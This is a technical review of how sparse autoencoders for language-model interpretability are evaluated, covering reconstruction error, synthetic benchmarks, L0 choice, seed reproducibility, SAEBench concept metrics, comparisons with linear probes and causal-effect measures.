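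SAE reconstruction errors are partly predictable. Engels and colleagues studied SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and found that a linear function of the original activation could typically predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. With L0 fixed, the unpredictable part of the error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew. SAEs trained on that part learned less interpretable latents, and Engels and colleagues suspect that it contains fewer features that a larger SAE would eventually learn. Both parts raised cross-entropy in proportion to their size, so neither was unusually harmful for its size.

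On balance, Gurnee's result is weak evidence for Goodhart's law. An SAE that leaves out some real features will make errors in the directions the model uses, and the better baselines suggest that these omissions account for most of the gap.

### Synthetic data with known features

An SAE can make ordinary reconstruction errors and still have the wrong latents, so comparing errors can't show whether an SAE that reconstructs well has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this on artificial activations whose features the researchers chose. Each activation has 100 numbers and is the sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their settings matched the number of features and roughly how many were active in each activation, which nobody knows for a real model.

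The researchers compared the TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch rather than the number on each token, and Matryoshka arranges its latents in nested groups. For each true feature, the researchers found the latent with the highest cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

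In the simpler of two settings, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for 3 of them. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

In the other setting, the most common features appeared in about 1 in 16 activations and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail that researchers see in language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

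An SAE can reconstruct well with so few correct latents partly because some features occur much more often than others. With this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE that learns them already explains a large part of the variance. The remaining latents don't have to match true features, because an SAE that can choose 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space can get fairly close to most activations even when few of the directions are right.

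In the harder setting, TopK recovered around five times as many true features as the other designs but had about the same explained variance, so explained variance was nearly useless for telling a much better dictionary from a worse one. But TopK was also trained on reconstruction error, and in the simpler setting this training led it to recover almost every true feature. Whether training on reconstruction error produces a bad dictionary therefore depends on the design of the SAE.

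*Sanity Checks* suggests that TopK does better because its hard limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions. An appendix plays down the result as an artifact of simplified data, because TopK SAEs, like the other designs, do little better on Gemma-2-2B than versions with random components. I don't think the Gemma tests show that TopK's advantage in recovery has gone, because they don't measure how many true features an SAE recovers.

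In a 2026 theoretical analysis, Cui, Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard SAEs generally shrink or lose the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Each feature in the synthetic data was present in only about 0.6% of activations on average, so this condition may be hard to meet.

### An L0 that is too low

For a real model, researchers have to choose L0 without knowing how many features are present. They usually plot sparsity against fidelity and treat L0 as a free choice, with lower L0 better at any given fidelity. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that if L0 is too low, a wrong dictionary can reconstruct activations better than the right one.

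Their smallest example has two perpendicular features, $v_1$ and $v_2$, each of length one. The SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. With the correct dictionary, it reconstructs $v_1$ perfectly when that feature is alone and misses one feature completely when both are present. Now tilt the first latent towards the second feature, so that it points along $0.6v_1 + 0.4v_2$:

| Features present | Share of activations | Squared error, correct latents | Squared error, mixed latent |
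| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $v_1$ only | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent is slightly wrong all the time, but it avoids the large error when both features are present. The average error falls by more than 60%, and the SAE no longer has a latent for $v_1$.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the second latent fixed at $v_2$. If it can change too, the SAE can do even better with the directions $v_1$ and $(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt{2}$. One latent then represents the first feature alone, the other represents the pair, and the error is zero with an L0 of 1. This is the dictionary of combinations from the colour example.

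They also prove a more general result for SAEs that use the same directions in the encoder and decoder and have no offsets. Suppose the latent for feature $i$ tilts slightly, to $v_i + \epsilon v_j$ rescaled to length one. Consider an activation that contains both features, with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, where latent $i$ fires but L0 is too low for latent $j$ to fire as well. The squared error in those two directions is

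$$\frac{(m_j - \epsilon m_i)^2}{1+\epsilon^2} \approx m_j^2 - 2\epsilon\, m_i m_j$$

so the benefit grows in proportion to $\epsilon$. On all other activations, the cost grows only with $\epsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error, and gradient descent will move away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

The proof doesn't establish how large the mixing will be, and it can be negligible. Its condition holds whenever some activations contain more features than the SAE can use. That was true of over 40% of the activations in the simpler synthetic setting above, yet TopK still recovered 99.9% of the features. In their own experiments, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no mixing when features occurred independently. When two features were positively correlated, the latent for one also included some of the other, and when they were negatively correlated,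 it subtracted some of the other. Independent features probably didn't mix because the trained SAEs do have offsets. An offset can add the average amount of a missing feature to every reconstruction, so mixing reduces the error further only when features are correlated.

A larger experiment tested 50 correlated features, with 11 present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. With an L0 of 18, some latents were correct and others were mixtures of features. With an L0 of 5, no latent was fully correct, yet the SAE had a lower reconstruction error than one that the researchers built from the true features and limited to the same L0. The mean squared errors were 2.73 and 4.88, respectively.

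This is a fairly pure case of Goodhart's law, since the SAE lowers its loss by making its features worse. The standard plot doesn't reveal the problem, because at every L0 below 11 the trained SAEs have lower error than the correct one. A training method that found the true features would look worse on the plot in that range. Raising L0 later in training doesn't fully fix the features. SAEs whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 kept many incorrect latents, while those whose L0 came down from 20 to 11 ended up with the right ones.

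Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to detect the problem in real models. If many latents have mixed in the same feature, the average similarity between pairs of decoder directions should rise. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, it suggested an L0 of about 200 to 250, roughly where the SAEs were also best at recognising labelled concepts. Most public SAEs that the researchers checked had an L0 below 100.

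I trust this more as a warning about very low L0 values than as an estimate of the right one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that on some layers the average is nearly flat over a wide range of L0. They also found signs that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may not be a single right value.

### How much synthetic data can tell us

A single synthetic counterexample is enough to prove that high explained variance doesn't guarantee correct features. Synthetic experiments don't show how often sparse autoencoders trained on language models reconstruct well with the wrong features, and a figure such as 7–9% depends heavily on how the researchers made the data.

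The synthetic and real tasks differ in how crowded the features are. In *Sanity Checks*, 20 features are present at once in a 100-dimensional space. If each has a strength of 1, their overlaps add up to random interference with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100}$, or about 0.45, along the direction of any absent feature. About 40 absent features will then look stronger than 1, twice the number present. If 160 of 73,728 randomly oriented features were present in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the interference would fall to 0.26, and only about 5 absent features would look that strong. The synthetic task may therefore be harder than the real one in this respect, though TopK's success shows that it can be solved.

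The 50 features in *Sparse but Wrong* are all perpendicular, so there is no superposition. That probably explains why a BatchTopK SAE could learn every feature there once L0 was right, but failed in *Sanity Checks* even with the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also ran smaller tests with overlapping features and saw the same mixing, with more noise.

Features in *Sanity Checks* occur independently, whereas in a language model, features such as "French" and "poetry" probably occur together more often than chance. *Sanity Checks* argues that realistic correlations would only make features harder to recover, and *Sparse but Wrong* gives some support to this. However, explained variance may remain a useful score when features are correlated. When *Sanity Checks* tested the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with more structured correlations, explained variance ranked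 them in almost the same order as feature recovery did.

Both studies also assume that activations are sums of fixed directions. Engels and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent some concepts as circles in several dimensions, which no single direction can capture. If a real model has many such features, the kind of dictionary these experiments test for may not exist, and it becomes less clear what "the right features" would mean.

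Researchers can check whether an SAE has found the directions they put into synthetic activations, but they can't check whether those directions matter to a later computation, because no network uses the activations. For the same reason, they can't measure cross-entropy or KL divergence on this data, so these results are direct evidence only against reconstruction error as a metric.

### Chess and Othello as answer keys

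Board games offer a compromise between synthetic data and ordinary language. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used small models trained on game transcripts. Their chess model predicts the next character in records such as "1.c4 Nf6 2.Nc3". It is given only this text, but researchers can recover the board position from its activations, so the model must keep track of the pieces. The model learned its own representations, and researchers can check them against facts determined by the rules of chess.

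The team listed about 1,000 properties of a chess position, from "knight on f3" to strategic ones such as whether there is a pin. To measure coverage, they found the latent that best predicted each property and averaged those latents' F1 scores. F1 combines how often a latent is right when it fires with what fraction of the true cases it catches. In one example, the best latent for a white pawn on b6 scored 0.99, the best for a black queen on h7 scored 0.23, and the average over all properties was 0.63.

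A latent with a low F1 score can still be meaningful. One that fires only when there is a black queen on h7, but in just 13% of such positions, would also score 0.23. It might represent the queen in one particular kind of attack. To allow for this, the team's other metric, board reconstruction, keeps every latent whose firing nearly always means that some property is present, and uses these latents together to reconstruct the boards of new games. Several narrow latents can do well on this metric even if each fires in few of the positions that have its property.

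Both metrics could distinguish between SAE designs, and the team reports that they correlated with SAE quality. This is more encouraging for the usual scores than the synthetic results in *Sanity Checks*, though a correlation across many SAEs doesn't rule out large mistakes about particular ones. The answer key is also only a list of properties that people thought of, so if the model represents the board in some other way, an SAE that found its true features could get a low score.

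### Dictionaries that change after the loss settles

Researchers have no list of a large language model's true features to check an SAE against, but they can train the SAE twice with different random seeds and compare the dictionaries. Braun and colleagues found that local SAEs on GPT-2 small mostly agreed across seeds. Two studies from 2026 show that this agreement can depend on how long training continues after the loss stops improving.

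In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a tiny transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). But for TopK SAEs, the average similarity between each direction and its closest match in another run kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73.

That figure needs a baseline, because the closest match among many random directions will have a similarity well above zero. Here the baseline was about 0.30, and the final similarity was 2.44 times that. On one layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model, SAEs of various sizes eventually reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline. These higher ratios don't show that the Pythia dictionaries agreed more closely, because random directions are less similar in a space with more dimensions, which lowers the baseline.

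*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, the reconstruction loss could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoder directions from different runs was within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement on when latents fired and on their effects lagged behind.

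The *Sanity Checks* experiments on Gemma-2-2B suggest how an SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong features. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. At that stage, two runs with different random starting points would have almost completely different decoder directions, even if their reconstruction scores were nearly identical.

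This failure differs from the one in *Sparse but Wrong*, where lowering the loss made the latents worse. Here, more training on the same loss made dictionaries more reproducible but barely improved the score. It is natural to stop training when the loss curve flattens, but doing so could produce a dictionary that mostly reflects its random seed.

Agreement between seeds can also mislead. When Liu reset latents that had stopped firing, similarity between runs jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, higher than any long run on that model reached without resets, and then fell below the level of SAEs trained without them. Liu attributes the jump to the training procedure, so measuring only at epoch 10 would have made an unsettled dictionary look the most reliable.

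## Measuring whether features match human concepts

Unlike comparisons of dictionaries across seeds, tests on labelled text use information that wasn't available in training. For example, if each biography in a set is labelled with the person's profession, an evaluator can check whether an SAE has a latent for nurses, even though its training never involved the label "nurse".

Five of SAEBench's eight metrics compare latents with concepts that people can name. Of the other three, RAVEL and an unlearning test measure changes in the language model's output, and the last is the familiar loss recovered score.

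### Finding a concept in a few latents

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activation, while a k-sparse probe can use only $k$ of an SAE's latents. Karvonen and colleagues apply k-sparse probes to 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying the language of a text or the sentiment of a product review. For each task, the evaluator does the following:

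1. Run the SAE on 4,000 labelled texts and average each latent's activity over the tokens of each text.
2. Keep the $k$ latents whose average activity differs most between texts with the concept and texts without it.
3. Train a logistic regression on those $k$ latents.
4. Measure its accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

The main results use $k=1$, so a high score means that a single latent works as a detector for the concept.

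This metric shares no term with the local or end-to-end loss, and its labels come from outside the training data. It only partly passes the other test of independence, that a score shouldn't change while the latents keep their directions and fire on the same tokens. Doubling a latent's activity wouldn't affect the logistic regression, which could halve the latent's weight to compensate, but it could affect which latents are selected, because that step compares raw activity. If one latent averages 10 on texts with the concept and 8 on the others, while a second averages 1 and 0, the evaluator would pick the first because its averages differ by more, although the second might separate the texts much better.

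SAEs beat the simplest baseline, a probe on single coordinates of the residual stream, which had an accuracy of 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. But the differences between SAEs are small. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 and versions with partly random components scored 0.69.

### Feature absorption

A latent can detect a concept well on average but unexpectedly miss some examples. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track the first letter of a token. In one Gemma Scope SAE, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. Yet it doesn't activate on the token "short", even though the language model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

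Latent 1085 represented the first letter instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. The researchers then prompted the model to name the token's first letter and ablated the active latents. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating the latent had no significant effect.

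This happens because of the sparsity penalty. As in the example of colours and shapes, a single latent that points halfway between two equally strong features can represent both, with perfect reconstruction and a lower penalty. Here the SAE only has to tilt its "short" latent towards "starts with S", without using any extra latents.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on toy data with four perpendicular features. An SAE with four latents recovered all the features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested. Absorption is an example of Goodhart's law because the SAE reduces the sparsity part of its loss by making a latent less faithful to its concept.

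The original absorption metric counted a token as absorbed if the probe correctly classified its first letter, none of the main latents for that letter activated, and ablation showed that another latent aligned with the probe had the dominant effect on the model's answer. The metric works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because beyond that layer the model has already copied the letter information to a later token, so ablating latents at the original token has little effect.

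SAEBench replaces the ablation with a calculation that works at any layer. Let $p$ be the probe's direction for a letter. On a token that meets the conditions for absorption, the score is

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{absorbing}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} f_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

If the main latents contribute 1 unit of the letter direction and other latents contribute 3, the score is 0.75. The evaluator averages this over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, counting the rest as zero. The new version can detect partial absorption, but it no longer checks whether the model's spelling depends on the absorbing latent.

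The absorption metric passes that test of independence because it uses the spelling of tokens, which is outside information. SAEBench's version can change when only activity levels change, because its formula includes them. Unusually, training tends to make this score worse, since absorption reduces the sparsity penalty. An SAE therefore can't do well on the metric just by optimising its loss harder.

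An SAE can score well on absorption for a bad reason. In SAEBench's first release, ReLU SAEs seemed to have relatively little absorption, but after the team improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. Karvonen and colleagues believe the earlier SAEs looked better because many of their latents never fired. When an SAE has few working latents for specific words, there are fewer that can fire in place of a general latent.

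### Automated interpretability

Sparse probing and absorption start with a concept and look for its latent, whereas automated interpretability starts with a latent and tests whether a language model can describe it.

SAEBench samples 1,000 live latents from each SAE. GPT-4o mini reads texts that activate a latent, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description. A judge then receives the description and 14 unmarked texts in random order. Two are among the texts that activate the latent most strongly, two come from a sample weighted by activity, and ten are random. The judge predicts which texts activate the latent, and its accuracy is the score.

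These proportions inflate scores. If the latent doesn't activate on any of the ten random texts, a judge that always predicts "inactive" is right 71% of the time. A Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents averaged 0.84 in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, which is less than halfway from 0.71 to a perfect score. The scores in *Sanity Checks* aren't comparable with SAEBench's because it used equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so always predicting "inactive" would score 50%.

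Automated interpretability does fairly well on the tests of independence. It is not part of the reconstruction loss or the sparsity loss, and rescaling a latent's activity would not change which texts activate it most. It also uses outside information, namely the judge's knowledge of language, which can apply to any latent without a labelled dataset.

An average interpretability score measures only whether the latents are describable, so an SAE could score well while missing most of the network's features. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues imagine an SAE in which almost every latent stands for one particular pair of words, while a small group of uninterpretable latents does the reconstruction. If the activation has 2,304 numbers and the SAE has 65,536 latents, that group could be only 3.5% of the latents, so it would hardly affect the average.

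Such an SAE would have a suspiciously high L0, but milder versions exist. Smith and colleagues report that both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have latents that fire very often and seem uninterpretable. They recommend also weighting each latent's score by how often it fires, so that the average reflects the latents a person would see when examining a text.

A latent can also be easy to describe without reflecting anything the network learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model.

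### Removing a concept from a classifier

Even when one latent detects a concept well, other latents may carry it too. For example, if an SAE spreads gender over hundreds of latents, one of them might still identify women's biographies quite well. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) therefore measure whether ablating a small group of latents removes the concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced both metrics.

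SCR begins with a deliberately misleading dataset. The evaluator trains a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. A separate probe learns to predict gender from the activations. Each latent gets an attribution score for gender,

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,\big(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{female}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{male}}\big)$$

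where $w$ holds the gender probe's weights and $\bar{f}_i$ is the latent's average activity on each group. A latent ranks highly if its direction affects the probe and its activity differs between women and men. The evaluator sets the top latents to zero, usually 20 of them, and tests the profession classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

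Here $A$ is accuracy, and the oracle is a classifier trained directly to predict profession. If ablation raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the oracle reaches 95%, the score is 0.43.

SCR automates a method in which a person inspected the latents and chose which to remove. The 2024 study tried a language model in that role, but scores with and without its judgement correlated at 0.81, so SAEBench omits the language model.

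TPP extends the idea to datasets without a built-in bias. The evaluator trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist, and finds the latents that contribute most to each. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablating the latents for class $i$. Written in terms of lost accuracy, the score is

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\,\big(A_j - A_{i,j}\big) - \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\,\big(A_j - A_{i,j}\big)$$

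If ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 points and the other probes' accuracy by 4 points on average, the dentist class adds the difference, 0.26, to the SAE's score before averaging across classes. An SAE scores zero if ablating latents doesn't lower any probe's accuracy, or lowers every probe's accuracy equally.

Neither metric shares a term with the training losses, and both use human labels. They fail the test of keeping the latents fixed, though. SAEBench typically adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after the ablation, so a probe with weights $w$ receives the original activation minus the ablated latents:

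$$w \cdot x' = w \cdot x - \sum_{i \in \text{ablated}} f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot w)$$

If shrinkage has cut a latent's activity to half its correct value, setting the latent to zero removes only half of what it should. Correcting the activity levels could then improve the score without changing what the latents mean.

The formula also leaves out the language model's later layers. Both metrics ablate latents but measure the effect on a probe, so they don't show that the network uses the concept. Suppose gender is encoded along a coordinate that no later layer uses. A probe could still detect it, and an SAE with one clean latent for that coordinate would do very well on SCR, even though ablating the latent wouldn't change any of the language model's predictions.

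Probes can pick up information that a network doesn't use. On the sparse probing tasks, linear probes reached 94% accuracy on the trained Pythia-1B and 84% on the copy with random weights. The random copy had not learned to use information about professions or sentiment, but its activations still contained enough information about the text for the probes to classify it.

An advantage of leaving out the later layers is that SCR and TPP don't favour SAEs trained on the model's predictions. But the metrics also give those SAEs no credit for latents that affect the model's output without matching a label.

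SCR and TPP are still used, although *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* advised against them in May 2026. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, from November 2026, reports both with 2 to 100 latents removed.

### Better concepts at slightly lower fidelity

Karvonen and colleagues used these metrics to test whether the usual plot of sparsity against fidelity identifies the best SAEs. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, P-anneal and Matryoshka) on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from about 20 to 1,000. They trained all the SAEs on the same text in the same order.

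The clearest disagreement concerned Matryoshka SAEs. Training requires each of their smaller nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. A more specific latent outside the group therefore can't cover "short" in place of a general latent such as "starts with S". This requirement reduces accuracy somewhat. At an L0 below 100, Matryoshka came fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs.

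At L0 values between 40 and 200, the largest Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B led on five of the eight metrics: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. (The project's website describes them only as "near best" on sparse probing.) Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs lead by 30–40% on metrics such as SCR and absorption. Someone choosing an SAE by loss recovered would have rejected the Matryoshka design, even though it did best at separating concepts.

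This is good evidence that relying on the standard plot can lead to choosing the wrong SAE, but the plot is still of some use. ReLU SAEs had the lowest loss recovered and also did worse than every other design on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL, so a bad score correctly identified a weak design. The other designs were often hard to tell apart on the new metrics. Matryoshka's lead often disappeared at L0 values above 200, and it had no advantage on SCR on Pythia-160M. Part of its success may come from the choice of tests, since the absorption metric measures a problem that training with nested groups discourages.

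Dictionary size produced a broader conflict between the metrics. The table shows what happened on Gemma-2-2B as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents:

| Metric | Most designs | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Slightly worse |
| SCR | Worse | Better |

Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents followed the same pattern as most designs, and their TPP scores also fell. A larger dictionary can therefore get a better standard score while becoming worse at keeping concepts in a few separate latents.

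Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs do worse because of feature splitting. If a small SAE represents gender with 20 latents and a large one uses 60, ablating 20 removes all of the gender information from the small SAE but perhaps only a third from the large one. When the researchers varied the number of ablated latents, however, most designs still did worse at the larger size. The larger SAEs may also have needed more training, since every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens.

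Whether the splitting is a fault depends on the language model. If the model represents female names, pronouns and job titles separately, an SAE with a latent for each is more accurate than one with a single latent for gender, even though it gets a lower SCR score.

### Comparison with methods that use no SAE

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another, so the best of them could still be worse than a method that doesn't use an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page.

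The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the activation at the last token. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, that used the original activations. The researchers scored all the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

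In their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one with the best validation score, and uses it on new data. They measured the practitioner's performance with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes. A likely reason is regressional Goodhart, since some of those 14 probes probably scored best on validation data by luck.

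The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data was poor, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should overfit less. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and randomly flipped up to half the labels. On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in any of these settings.

They also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. It fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. This makes it a poor general detector for living rooms, but it may accurately represent something the model uses for English text.

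A weak baseline made SAE probes look more useful than they were. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat baselines that saw only the last token 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% for SAE probes that also used only the last token. They then added a baseline that could use every token, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

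They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Most of these designs aimed to improve the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, so this is further evidence that improving that trade-off does not necessarily produce latents that match concepts better.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a single task in more depth, which was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with different jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's safety training). The prompts included harmful requests that looked innocent and harmless ones that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

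An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on validation data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data well. A probe on around 20 latents fit it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. For Gemma Scope SAEs, this lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on the new ones. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly on the new prompts, and an average fidelity score on ordinary text could easily miss such a loss.

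SAEs were useful for finding mistakes in the data. Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated the classes and noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before comparing the methods, and the fix probably helped the linear probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with SAEs but could reproduce them with ordinary probes.

After these results, Google DeepMind's team made basic SAE research a lower priority. The results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as classifiers, but weaker evidence that their latents fail to match the network's features. A linear probe uses labels to find the best direction for one task, while an SAE learns its directions without labels. If harmful intent is a mixture of many features, a classifier limited to a few latents might do worse than a probe even with a perfect dictionary.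 Smith and colleagues say they became less sure that even an optimal SAE should outperform a probe.

### Features without labels

Tests that use labelled concepts examine only a tiny part of an SAE's dictionary. With $k=1$, SAEBench's 35 probing tasks examine at most 35 latents, or about 0.05% of an SAE with 65,000 latents. TPP has ten classes and ablates 20 latents for each, so it covers at most 200 latents, or about 0.3%. An SAE could score well on both even if most of its latents meant nothing.

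A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may not represent the concept the way the label does. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that label-based metrics behaved differently on Pythia-160M for this reason, since that model probably has weaker representations of concepts such as professions. Smith and colleagues say their model may have no basic feature for harmful intent, and the linear probe may have combined many other features.

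A network may also use features that people have no word for. No labelled dataset will include them, and automated interpretability does not solve the problem because it depends on a description in words. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that relying on human concepts can overlook important latents. If an SAE lost a latent for a feature that the network depends on but nobody can describe, and gained one that clearly matched the concept of a dentist, its scores on TPP and automated interpretability could both go up.

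## Measuring whether features matter to the model

An evaluator who changes latents and watches what the model does can notice that a feature has been lost, even if nobody has a word for it. If the model's answers depend on a feature, removing a latent that matches it should change those answers. This tests whether the latent has an effect, while a label only shows that it occurs together with a concept.

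### The effect of one latent

The evaluator first chooses a number $m$ to compute from the model's output. For a text that begins "The parents", $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the causal effect of a latent as

$$\text{effect}_i = m(f_i \leftarrow f_i') - m$$

where $m(f_i \leftarrow f_i')$ is the value after the evaluator changes the latent's activity from $f_i$ to $f_i'$ and lets the later layers run as usual. Ablation uses $f_i' = 0$. A swap uses the latent's activity on a second text, such as "The parent". In practice the evaluator adds $(f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$ to the activation, which leaves the other latents and the SAE's reconstruction error as they were.

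Measuring every effect exactly takes one extra run of the model per latent. Attribution patching estimates them all together by assuming that $m$ changes in a straight line:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx (f_i' - f_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i} = (f_i' - f_i)\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m\big)$$

A single backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla_x m$, which can be used for all the latents at that layer. Suppose a latent has an activity of 2 on "The parents" and 0 on "The parent", and $m$ rises by 0.5 per unit of activity. The estimated effect of the swap is $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$, so the odds of "are" over "is" fall by a factor of about 2.7.

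The estimate fails when $m$ doesn't change linearly with the latent's activity. Suppose $m$ rises by 3 per unit until the activity reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activity of 2 the slope is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, but ablating the latent lowers $m$ by 3. Marks and colleagues therefore average the slope at ten points between the two activities. In this example the average slope is 1.5, and multiplying it by the change in activity, $-2$, gives the correct effect of $-3$. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, they found the simpler estimate accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the effect.

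Even exact ablation can miss a latent that the network uses. If two latents each supply one unit and the later layer needs only one in total, removing either latent leaves $m$ unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 3. An SAE that splits one feature over several latents can easily create this situation.

### When importance is measured by the training loss

Suppose an evaluator chooses KL divergence as $m$ and uses it to test an end-to-end SAE. The result is then partly fixed in advance, and for the SAEs of Braun and colleagues one can work out by how much. Their loss is the KL divergence plus $\phi$ times the sum of the activity levels. Multiply the encoder weights and offset of latent $i$ by a number close to 1. Because the encoder uses a ReLU, this multiplies the latent's activity by the same number on every token and changes nothing else in the SAE. Once training has converged, no small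 change of this kind can lower the loss, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f_i\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial f_i}\right] + \phi\,\mathbb{E}[f_i] = 0$$

The attribution estimate for ablating the latent is $-f_i\,\partial \mathrm{KL}/\partial f_i$, and by this equation its average over the training text is $\phi\,\mathbb{E}[f_i]$. Every live latent therefore looks important, in proportion to its mean activation. A latent that works through an operation the network doesn't normally use gets the same score as an equally active latent that matches a real feature.

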